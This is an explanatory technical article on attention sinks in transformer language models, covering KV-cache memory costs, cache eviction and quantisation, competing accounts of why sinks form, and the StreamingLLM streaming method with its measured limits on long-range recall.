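# Attention sinks in streaming generation, KV-cache eviction and KV-cache quantisation, and the risks of relying on them

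## The KV cache and the tokens that absorb attention

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives far more of a language model's attention than its content warrants. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while trying to run chat models over very long conversations in a fixed amount of memory. The models broke down once the software deleted the first few tokens from memory, although those tokens carried almost no meaning. Many methods that shorten or compress a model's memory of past text now leave the sinks untouched. The reason lies in how a model computes attention and what it stores between one token and the next.

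### Tokens and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and one token covers an average of 3.94 characters on a sample of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

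Attention is the step in which a token's hidden state takes in information from earlier tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads that run side by side, each with its own learned weights. From every token a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and the closeness of each match determines how much of that token's value goes into the result. For the token at position t:

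s_j = (q_t · k_j) / √d

α_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_t))

o_t = α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + … + α_t v_t

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product in the first line is large when query and key point the same way. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores s_j into attention weights α_j. These weights are always positive and sum to one.

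Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot reduce its total attention when nothing in the text is relevant. If four tokens have scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.98 and the other three get less than 0.007 each. Subtracting 10 from all four scores would mean that no key matches the query well, but the weights would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, sets out a widely discussed explanation that sinks collect the attention a head does not need for relevant tokens.

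### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill, and then generates the reply one token at a time, a phase called decode. Every decode step needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens in every layer. These vectors never change, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Serving software therefore stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Prefill fills the cache, and each decode step reads it and adds one more token's entries. The model uses each query only once, so it doesn't need to store queries.

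The size of the cache follows from the shape of the model. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the standard formula: two vectors (a key and a value), times the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads per layer, times the entries per vector, times the bytes per entry. Llama-3.1-8B makes a convenient example. It is a model with eight billion parameters whose weights Meta published in July 2024. It has 32 layers. Each layer has 32 query heads, but groups of four share one set of keys and values, so there are only 8 key-value heads to store. Each vector has 128 entries, and each entry takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format:

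2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB per token

According to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, the model accepts up to 128K (131,072) tokens, or roughly half a million characters of English. At 128 KiB per token, the KV cache for one conversation of that length takes up 16 GiB. The model's eight billion weights, at 2 bytes each, take up about as much.

Measurements on running systems agree with the formula. For a model with 36 layers, *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) gives 144.00 KiB per token from the formula and 143.98 KiB calculated from the capacity that the serving program vLLM reported. Total memory use tends to be somewhat higher because of padding and temporary buffers, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes.

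A cache of this size uses up memory and slows generation. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 GB of memory, so after loading Llama-3.1-8B it has room for only three full-length conversations. Singh shows that decode on long texts spends its time moving data out of memory, with the arithmetic units mostly idle. An H100 can read 3.35 TB per second, so reading a 16 GiB cache takes about five milliseconds, and the processor has to do this for every new token. Serving many users at once does not help much, because one reading of the weights can serve all of them but each conversation has its own cache to read.

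Newer architectures need much less cache memory per token. By Raschka's figures, DeepSeek V3, a far larger model than Llama-3.1-8B, needs 68.6 KiB per token, and DeepSeek V4-Pro needs about 9.6 KiB for the part of its cache that keeps growing. That part grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a million-token conversation still needs about 9 GiB.

### Eviction and quantisation

Operators who want a smaller cache without changing the model have two main options, and both of them lose information.

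KV-cache quantisation keeps every token but stores its keys and values in fewer bits. *Minima-KV* (2026) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, where going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the cache from 65,536 to 32,768 bytes per token. At 4 bits an entry can take only 16 values, and at 2 bits only four. The stored vectors therefore differ slightly from the ones the model computed, and this error affects the scores, the weights and the output of the formula above.

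Eviction permanently deletes the entries of some tokens and leaves the others unchanged. The eviction policy is the rule for choosing which entries to delete, and the retention is the fraction kept. Methods that keep the whole cache in memory but read only part of it at each step save time, but they do not count as eviction because they delete nothing. Singh stresses that eviction is irreversible. If the user's next question depends on a deleted passage, the model cannot read it again. At best, the vectors of later tokens contain some trace of the passage, because the model computed them while it was still in the cache.

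The savings from quantisation and eviction multiply. Storing entries in 4 bits divides the cache by four, and retaining only 25% of them divides it by four again, so the 16 GiB cache in the Llama example shrinks to about 1 GiB. The damage is harder to predict, partly because eviction also changes the weights of the tokens that stay. Deleting a token can therefore do harm even when its content wasn't needed. In the earlier example with scores 5, 0, 0 and 0, suppose the policy deletes the first token. The other three now share all the attention, so the weight of each rises from less than 0.007 to 0.333, about fifty times as much. If those tokens had nothing useful to contribute, the head now mixes in about fifty times as much irrelevant content.

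Researchers often measure the damage by perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A Llama 3 model that gave every token the same probability would score about 128,000, the size of its vocabulary. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a cache of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5.40 when the cache kept the first four tokens along with the most recent ones, and 5,158 when it kept only recent ones.

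Perplexity easily detects a collapse of that kind, but it is much less sensitive to a small, specific loss. A model that has lost one sentence of its instructions may predict the other ten thousand tokens of a text as well as before, so the average will barely change.

### What counts as an attention sink

A sink is a token that both receives very high attention and carries little content. Su and colleagues insist on the second trait because any important word would be expected to receive high attention.

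For the first trait their survey gives a threshold. Let A_ij be the weight that token i gives to token j in some head, in a text of L tokens. Token j passes if

A_1j + A_2j + … + A_Lj > τ × μ

where μ is the average of these totals over all tokens and τ is a large number, 1,000 in the earlier work that the survey cites. The average is easy to work out. Each of the L tokens gives out exactly one unit of attention, so L units fall on L tokens and μ is exactly 1. With τ at 1,000, a sink is a token that collects more than 1,000 units.

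This makes the test much stricter for short texts than for long ones. No token can pass in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. In a text of 4,000 tokens, a token needs an average weight of more than a quarter, while in one of 131,072 tokens, less than 1% is enough. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead count a head as having a sink if the first token receives an average weight above 0.3. This measure also changes with text length, so they compare models on texts of equal length, typically 64 tokens. By their count, 99% of the heads in the base version of Llama-3-8B have a sink on the first token. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the threshold. The exact cut-off hardly matters for the largest models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of all attention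 in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the first token.

Neither test checks content. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests a practical way to do so, which is to look for a high attention weight combined with a short value vector. In the third line of the attention formula, a token contributes its weight times its value, so a value close to zero adds almost nothing, however large the weight. The first token fits this description. Gu and colleagues found that its value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens.

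The content of the first token seems to matter very little. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of their book with line breaks, perplexity rose only from 5.40 to 5.60. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B random tokens instead of language, 91% of its heads still had a sink on the first one. The token's position matters more, though sinks also occur elsewhere, for instance on punctuation marks.

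A token that gets attention because it is informative behaves quite differently from an attention sink, and one head in Gemma 7B shows both cases. Barbero and colleagues found that this head attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token, the special beginning-of-sequence marker that many models expect in first position. The apostrophe has the longest value vector of the tokens they plotted and the BOS token has the shortest. So the head changes the hidden state a good deal when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to the BOS token, although the attention weight is high in both cases. An eviction policy that ranks tokens by attention weight alone cannot distinguish the two.

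The sink is also easy to confuse with the system prompt, the rules and background information that an operator places before the conversation. Both sit at the start of the text, but they are different tokens. In the format prescribed by Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, a prompt opens with a begin-of-text marker (the model's BOS token), a marker that opens a header, the word "system" and a marker that closes the header. The text of the system prompt comes after these four tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that keeping four initial tokens was generally enough to restore normal perplexity in the models they tested. With the Llama format, a policy that kept only the first four tokens and the most recent text would preserve the opening markers but, in a long conversation, discard all of the operator's instructions.

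Sink protection means exempting the sink tokens from eviction, or keeping them at full precision while the rest of the cache is stored in fewer bits. It takes very little memory: in Llama-3.1-8B, four tokens occupy 512 KiB of a cache that can reach 16 GiB. In the experiment on the book, the model worked only if those tokens were kept. How far an operator can rely on sink protection depends on what it preserves in a compressed cache and what can still be lost from the other tokens.

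## Why sinks form and what they do in the computation

Researchers have traced in some detail how a sink forms in the first few layers of a trained model, but they agree less on why training produces one.

### How the first token becomes a sink

Each layer of a model such as Llama has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the token's hidden state, so a large number written by one block stays there until a later block cancels it. Each block works on a normalised copy of the hidden state, rescaled to a fixed length.

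The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. Every later token gets an average of several value vectors, which cancels part of their variation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace sinks to this difference. In Llama-2-7B, they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a new sink. Amplifying how far a token's attention output deviates from the average output also created a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not.

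An early feed-forward block then turns this difference into massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines these as values in the hidden state that exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 or more times the median size. In Llama-2-7B they appear after the second layer, always in the same two of the hidden state's 4,096 entries, or channels. Over 100 texts, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, while the median size was about 0.2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer.

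Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain the jump. For the affected channels, the feed-forward block behaves roughly like this:

output in channel k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

Here h is the normalised hidden state, s is a direction that all the affected channels share, and λ_k is a very large factor. A token whose hidden state points along s gets very large values in all these channels, and other tokens get almost nothing. Because the first token attends only to itself, its attention step is the same linear operation in every prompt, and this operation turns its hidden state towards s. When each token of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary was placed in first position, 99.77% of them developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so in later positions.

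Normalisation then removes nearly all information about which token produced the hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, it rescales the hidden state to a length of √4096 = 64 before applying a learned scale factor. Before that factor is applied, a hidden state with entries of 2,557 and −1,507 and values around 0.2 elsewhere becomes a vector with entries of about 55 and −32 and values below 0.01 elsewhere. The next attention block therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the text, and computes almost the same key and value from it.

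In heads with a sink, most queries point in nearly the same direction as this constant key. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama-3-8B is short, and so is its value. The key's dot product with these queries is still high because the cosine of the angle between them is large enough to make up for the short key. Softmax is exponential, so a moderate gap in scores can give one key most of the attention weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a key that scores 8.3 above all the others gets 80% of the weight.

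A short value is the only way such a head can stay inactive. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove this in a study of vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Suppose a sink holds at least 1 − ε of the weight, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink holds 99% of the attention weight, the output vector has length at most 0.05, and V is 1, then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.061.

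### What deleting a sink does to the other weights

The effect of deletion follows from the softmax formula. Let Z be the sum of exp(s_j) over all tokens, and let the sink be token 1 with weight p = exp(s_1) / Z. Deleting it leaves a sum of Z − exp(s_1) = (1 − p)Z. Each remaining token then gets the weight

α′_j = exp(s_j) / ((1 − p)Z) = α_j / (1 − p)

and the head's output becomes

o′ = (o − p v_1) / (1 − p)

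If the sink's value v_1 is close to zero, this is approximately o / (1 − p). With p = 0.8, the factor is 1 / 0.2 = 5. If the four weights are 0.8, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, removing the sink changes the other three to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their proportions are unchanged, so the output points in the same direction but is five times as long, which turns a small update to the hidden state into a large one.

The factor rises steeply with p, from 2 at p = 0.5 to 10 at p = 0.9 and 100 at p = 0.99. Barbero and colleagues found that the first token receives an average weight above 0.8 in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Deleting the first token would therefore multiply the other weights at least fivefold, on average, in roughly three quarters of all heads in the two larger models.

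The formula is exact for one head whose queries and keys stay the same. In a whole model, each head has its own p and therefore its own factor, so the combined output of a layer changes direction as well as length. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from that distorted state, which compounds the damage. This is how losing a few nearly empty tokens could ruin the model's predictions in the experiment on the book.

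Fesser and colleagues tested the effects of a sink's value and its attention weight separately. In pretrained vision transformers, they found that setting the value vectors of sinks to zero made little difference to the final representations when those vectors were already very short. Removing the attention to these sinks or giving them ordinary value vectors was disruptive. Unlike language models, vision transformers let every token attend to every other, but the softmax arithmetic is the same.

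Gu and colleagues trained models in which each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens, and found that the oldest token still in the window typically did not become a sink. They saw the same in Mistral-7B. The way sinks form suggests why. That token had earlier tokens to attend to when the model processed it, so it never developed the massive activations of a first token, and its stored key does not change afterwards.

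### The no-op account

The simplest explanation for why training produces sinks is that they are a by-product of softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one. The sink receives the attention that the head cannot use. Because the sink's value vector is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output, so it is effectively a "no-op".

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need sinks to solve some tasks. In the task it analyses, one token in the text is a trigger. At that position the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the BOS token, and at every other position it must output zero. A model with a single layer of softmax attention can get arbitrarily close to solving this task only if it puts nearly all its attention weight on the BOS token at every non-trigger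 position. The proof is by contradiction. If the model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens where the output must be zero, their values would have to be close to zero, and the model could not return their average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the paper proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position.

The same task needs no sink if the model uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs an exact solution that gives the BOS token no weight. The task is artificial, though it resembles what the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does.

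Gu and colleagues tested the role of the sum-to-one rule by training language models from scratch. In their standard model, which had about 60 million parameters excluding word embeddings, 18.2% of heads had a sink on the first token. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, cut the share to 0.4% and slightly improved validation loss (3.70 against 3.73). When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total, making them sum to one again, sinks returned in 30.2% of heads. At one billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid also cut the share, from 45.1% to 2.5%, with slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07).

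This is strong evidence that normalisation causes sinks. It also shows that language modelling does not require them, at least in models of that size. The second finding does not extend to models already trained with softmax, because their other weights have adapted to the sink.

### The bias account

Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as biases, meaning constants that a model adds regardless of its input. Their main evidence comes from changing these few activations in Llama-2 models at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 in the 13B model and from 5.47 to infinity in the 7B model. Setting them to their averages over other texts left perplexity unchanged in both models. The model depends on these activations even though they carry no information about the particular text.

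*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* splits the attention output in Llama-2-7B into the contribution from sinks and the contribution from all other tokens. The sinks' contribution was nearly identical at every position, so in effect the head adds a constant vector to its output, which the paper calls an implicit attention bias. In a GPT-2 model trained with an extra learned key and value in each head to serve as an explicit bias, massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same.

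A no-op is a bias whose constant is zero. The two accounts differ on whether the sink's value matters. If the sink only has to hold attention weight, a value of zero should work as well as any other, but if the model relies on the added constant, a zero value would hurt the model's output. The collapse after zeroing massive activations doesn't show which account is right, because zeroing them changes the sink's key as well as its value, and without the right key the attention weight spreads to other tokens.

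Gu and colleagues ran a more telling experiment, in which they gave each head an extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero. This key became the sink in 73.3% of heads, no head had a sink on the first token any more, and validation loss was 3.72, against 3.73 for the standard model. Adding a learned value without a key left 17.5% of heads with a sink on the first token, about as many as before. When they gave the extra key a fixed, non-zero value instead, attention moved back to the first token as they increased the length of that value vector. Heads in these small models used the sink as a place to put attention without adding an unwanted constant to their output.

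Larger models may use both kinds of sink. In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found sinks in the early and middle layers whose values were less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers they found "broadcast" sinks, which had values of ordinary length and added much the same vector to every token. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution changed the model's output. Cache compression therefore needs to protect the keys of both kinds, but an error in the value should do little harm in a sink with a small value and could do much more in a broadcast sink.

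### The over-mixing account

Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, so the hidden states of different tokens grow more alike over many layers. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this process, because a head that attends to the sink mixes almost nothing. Their account is compatible with the no-op account and offers a reason why a model benefits from having so many idle heads.

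The argument rests on a bound on how much a change in one token's input can affect another token's final hidden state. The bound sums over all paths through the layers from the first token to the second, counting each path in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. If a sink takes 80% of the attention, the weight on each step between two ordinary tokens falls to a fifth of what it would be without the sink, and the contribution of a path with two such steps falls to a twenty-fifth. In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" disturbed the hidden states of other tokens far more when the BOS token was absent.

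On this account, sinks should become stronger as models get deeper and texts get longer. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the first prediction, although those models also differ in other ways. To test the second, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer sequences had many.

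Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a result that is hard to reconcile with this. They trained seven-billion-parameter models and varied which positions in the text counted towards the training loss. When all positions counted, the share of heads with a sink was similar at maximum lengths of 256 tokens (42.1%) and 4,096 tokens (46.0%). When only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted, the share fell to 13.0%, although perplexity stayed at 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction, and that short contexts in training create them.

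One experiment changed sequence length in small models, and the other changed which predictions counted in much larger ones, so their results do not directly conflict. Both could hold if sinks appear only above some minimum length and become common only with short-range prediction. But one model predicted long texts equally well with less than a third as many sink heads, which is evidence against the stronger claim that long-context learning requires widespread sinks.

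### One circuit in GPT-2, other circuits elsewhere

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation of how a particular model implements its sink. It studies the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 marks position by adding a learned vector to each token, and it adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of the query bias with a given key is the same for every attending token, so a key that points along the query bias attracts attention from all of them.

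The first-layer feed-forward block turns the position vector for position 1 into a signal with very large values in three channels. In later layers, the key weights map those channels onto the direction of the query bias, so the first token's key points that way. The researchers tested each step on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of a passage to position 1 in the middle and later layers.

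| Change to the model | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Same swap with the untransformed position vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Remove the three large channels from the key weights | 0.367 |
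| Remove three random channels from the key weights | 0.563 |

This sink forms because of the token's position, and the token's identity has almost no effect. The query bias and the three channels explain only part of the sink, since it still receives a good deal of attention weight when either is missing.

Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that none of these parts is essential to sinks in general. Many models have strong sinks without a query bias, and other experiments have found sinks in models without feed-forward blocks or without any position encoding. Sinks seem to form during training from whatever parts the architecture has.

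Sinks can form even without massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with a different arrangement of normalisation steps, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, while the share of sink heads fell only from 46.0% to 42.0%. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also suppressed massive activations while keeping sinks. It argues that massive activations help stabilise training by absorbing the pressure that sinks put on gradients, the signals used to adjust a model's weights. The collapse in Llama-2 is consistent with these results, because a model that learned to build its sink from massive activations cannot switch to another method after training. The results also mean that software that detects sinks by searching for massive activations could miss them in some architectures.

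### Sinks later in the text

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in many models, tokens beyond the first also have massive activations and attract concentrated attention. In Llama-2-13B and GPT-2 only the first token has these activations, but in Llama-2-7B the first full stop or line break has them too. Given the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", Llama-2-7B concentrates its attention on "Summer" and the first full stop. In other models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, massive activations also occur on other punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

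Full stops and line breaks can become sinks because they behave much like a first token. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, such tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, whatever comes before them. They are therefore averaged little with other tokens, and the feed-forward block amplifies them as it does the first token. Training data also affects where sinks form. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink moved to the second token.

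A policy that keeps only the first four tokens and the most recent text will eventually delete a sink on a later full stop. Suppose the first token has an attention weight of 0.5, a later full stop has 0.3, and all other tokens share 0.2. Deleting the full stop multiplies the remaining weights by 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, and most of the freed attention goes to the first token. Deleting both sinks multiplies the remaining weights by five. Keeping the first token can therefore prevent a collapse even when a later sink is lost, but the ordinary tokens still get over 40% more weight than they would with the full cache.

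## Streaming with a few initial tokens and a sliding window

A chat assistant that runs all day has to process an open-ended stream of text in a fixed amount of memory. Xiao and colleagues proposed StreamingLLM for this situation. It is a cache policy that permanently keeps the first four tokens of the stream and discards all others except the most recent. It works on existing models without retraining.

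### Four ways to process a long text

Full attention keeps every token, so the cache grows without limit and eventually exceeds the longest sequence used in training, which is 4,096 tokens for Llama-2. On the 65,000-token book described earlier, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,641 with full attention, even though its sinks stayed in the cache.

A plain sliding window keeps only the L most recent tokens. The computation per token stops rising once the window is full, but prediction quality collapses when the window drops the first token.

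A recomputed window also uses only the L most recent tokens, but it discards their keys and values after each step and processes the tokens again as if they were a complete text. The oldest token in the window then has nothing before it to attend to, so it can become a sink as the first token of any text does. Predictions stay good, but the model repeats a great deal of work.

StreamingLLM costs as little as the plain window and predicts as well as the recomputed one. Xiao and colleagues compared all four methods on the same book:

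| Method | Tokens in use | Attention work per new token | Perplexity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | All T so far | Proportional to T | 5,641 | Growing memory, unfamiliar positions |
| Plain window | Last L | Proportional to L | 5,158 | Collapse once the first token leaves |
| Recomputed window | Last L | Proportional to L² | 5.43 | Slow |
| StreamingLLM | First 4 and last L − 4 | Proportional to L | 5.40 | No access to evicted text |

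For 65,000 tokens and L = 1,024, each head computes about 67 million query-key scores with a plain window or StreamingLLM, 2.1 billion with full attention and 34 billion with a recomputed window. Recomputation needs fewer scores than full attention only when the text is longer than L² tokens, which is about a million here.

### Numbering positions within the cache

At each step, StreamingLLM does the following in every layer:

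1. It adds the new token's key and value to the cache.
2. If the cache is over its limit, it deletes the oldest token after the first four.
3. It numbers the remaining tokens consecutively from 0.
4. It applies these position numbers to the keys and the new query, and computes attention as usual.

The numbering matters because of how models represent position. Llama-2, Falcon and Pythia use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair with rotation rate θ, a query at position m and a key at position n contribute

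|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

to the dot product, where φ is the angle between the two before rotation. The score therefore depends on the distance m − n and not on the absolute positions.

In the example that Xiao and colleagues give, the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the model is processing token 9. Tokens 4 and 5 are gone, and the numbering closes the gap:

| Place in the text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
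|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the cache | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Renumbering leaves token 9 one step from token 8 and three steps from token 6, but shortens its distance from token 3, a sink, from six to four. Distances within the recent text stay the same, and only the sinks move closer. In a full cache of 1,024 tokens, no distance exceeds 1,023, however long the stream gets. With the original numbers, the distance to the sinks would keep growing until it exceeded any distance the model was trained on.

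A token's position in the cache changes during streaming. When token 10 arrives and token 6 leaves, token 7 moves from position 5 to position 4. A key stored after rotation would still have the angle for its old position, so StreamingLLM has to store keys unrotated and rotate them at each step. MPT models instead use ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score. For these models, StreamingLLM calculates the penalty from cache positions.

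The memory requirement is fixed. Xiao and colleagues write "4+1020" for a cache with four initial and 1,020 recent tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, at 128 KiB per token, it takes up

1,024 × 128 KiB = 128 MiB

which is 1/128 of the 16 GiB that a full-length conversation needs. An H100 can read it in about 40 microseconds instead of five milliseconds. The memory left over after loading the weights, which has room for three full-length conversations, could hold nearly 500 caches of this size. Llama-2-7B, whose heads do not share keys and values, needs four times as much per token and therefore 512 MiB.

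### How many initial tokens a model needs

The line-break test of Xiao and colleagues showed that the initial positions matter far more than the words that occupy them. To find out how many of these positions the cache needs, they varied the number of initial tokens while holding the total cache size constant, at 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others. These are the perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books:

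| Initial tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 17.90 | 460.29 | 21.62 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 11.95 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 12.12 | 15.00 | 12.09 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 12.09 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 12.12 | 14.98 | 12.02 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that keeping one or two initial tokens is not enough and that four generally are. Their figures support this only for Llama-2-7B, since the other three models recover fully with a single token. They suggest that Llama-2 needs several because most of its training sequences began with a random token instead of the BOS token, which Meta had added to each paragraph before cutting the text into sequences. Small models that Xiao and colleagues trained with a dedicated sink token needed only that token.

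The damage from losing all the initial tokens also varies widely between models. Falcon-7B gets noticeably worse, while Llama-2-7B becomes useless. A lower sink weight p would explain less damage, because deleting these tokens multiplies the remaining attention weights by 1/(1 − p).

As long as the attention sinks stay in the cache, window size has surprisingly little effect on perplexity. With four initial tokens, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 9.73 with a total cache of 512 tokens, 9.08 with 2,048 and 9.59 with 4,096. MPT-7B did slightly better with 256 tokens (14.12) than with 2,048 (14.99). Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not fully use their context. It also means that perplexity on books is a poor test of memory, since a model with only the last page in its cache scores about as well as one with several pages.

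### Four million tokens, and what the speedup compares

For their longest tests, Xiao and colleagues joined the 100 books of a standard test set into one text of more than four million tokens, about a thousand times the length of the sequences Llama-2 was trained on. They tested ten models from the Llama-2, Falcon, Pythia and MPT families, with 2.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Perplexity stayed stable to the end, apart from fluctuations where one book ended and the next began.

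"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" also tested question answering, by joining multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark and their answers into one stream. On the easier set, Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.37% correctly with a StreamingLLM cache of 1,024 tokens, against 91.29% when it received each question separately. With a plain sliding window of the same size it answered 0.12% correctly, and with full attention it ran out of memory. Each question is independent of the earlier ones, so the model can drop them without losing anything it needs.

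The paper's best-known efficiency figure is a speedup of up to 22.2 times per token, which Xiao and colleagues measured with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on an Nvidia A6000 processor. The speedup is relative to a recomputed window, the only alternative that also kept perplexity low on these long texts. Both methods use about the same amount of memory, but the speedup increases with the window length L, because computation per token grows linearly with L in StreamingLLM and quadratically with recomputation. The figure does not measure the gain over ordinary serving with a full cache. That gain depends on the length of the text, and there is none for a short conversation that fits in the window, because StreamingLLM has nothing to evict.

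### Fluent text without long-term memory

StreamingLLM lets a model keep generating text, but the model cannot attend to evicted tokens. Xiao and colleagues say this in their conference slides, where they write "Non-stop chatting ≠ Infinite context". The abstract of the StreamingLLM paper says that models can generalise to "infinite sequence length", which readers could easily mistake for a claim that the model can use everything it has read. "Endless fluency", a phrase from the title of Hugging Face's *Attention Sinks in LLMs for endless fluency*, describes the result better.

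Xiao and colleagues measured the limit with a test they call StreamEval. The model reads a long series of lines, each 23 tokens long and containing a piece of information, and after every ten lines it has to answer a question about an earlier one. In the main version the answer is always 20 lines back, or 460 tokens, and accuracy stayed reasonable as the text approached 120,000 tokens. In a second version they moved the answer further back. The model was Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct, a variant adapted to texts of 32,000 tokens, and the table gives its accuracy in per cent for four cache sizes, each including four initial tokens:

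| Distance to the answer, in tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.80 | 84.60 | 81.15 | 77.65 |
| 1,840 | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 | 73.80 |
| 2,300 | 0.00 | 61.60 | 50.10 | 40.50 |
| 4,600 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.75 | 46.90 |
| 9,200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.70 |
| 13,800 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28.50 |
| 18,400 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each figure averages 100 samples of 100 questions, so 0.00 means that the model answered none of the 10,000 questions correctly. Accuracy falls to zero as soon as the answer has left the window. Inside the window, a larger cache often gives worse results at the same distance. At 2,300 tokens, accuracy drops from 61.60% to 40.50% as the cache grows from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

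Evicted text may leave a trace in later tokens' vectors, and that trace could in principle travel far, because the tokens in each window drew on earlier ones in the layer below. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) gives the theoretical reach of a sliding window as its length times the number of layers. For a window of 2,044 tokens and the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, that is about 65,000 tokens. But the result of zero at 2,300 tokens shows that this indirect route did not preserve a specific fact even slightly beyond the window.

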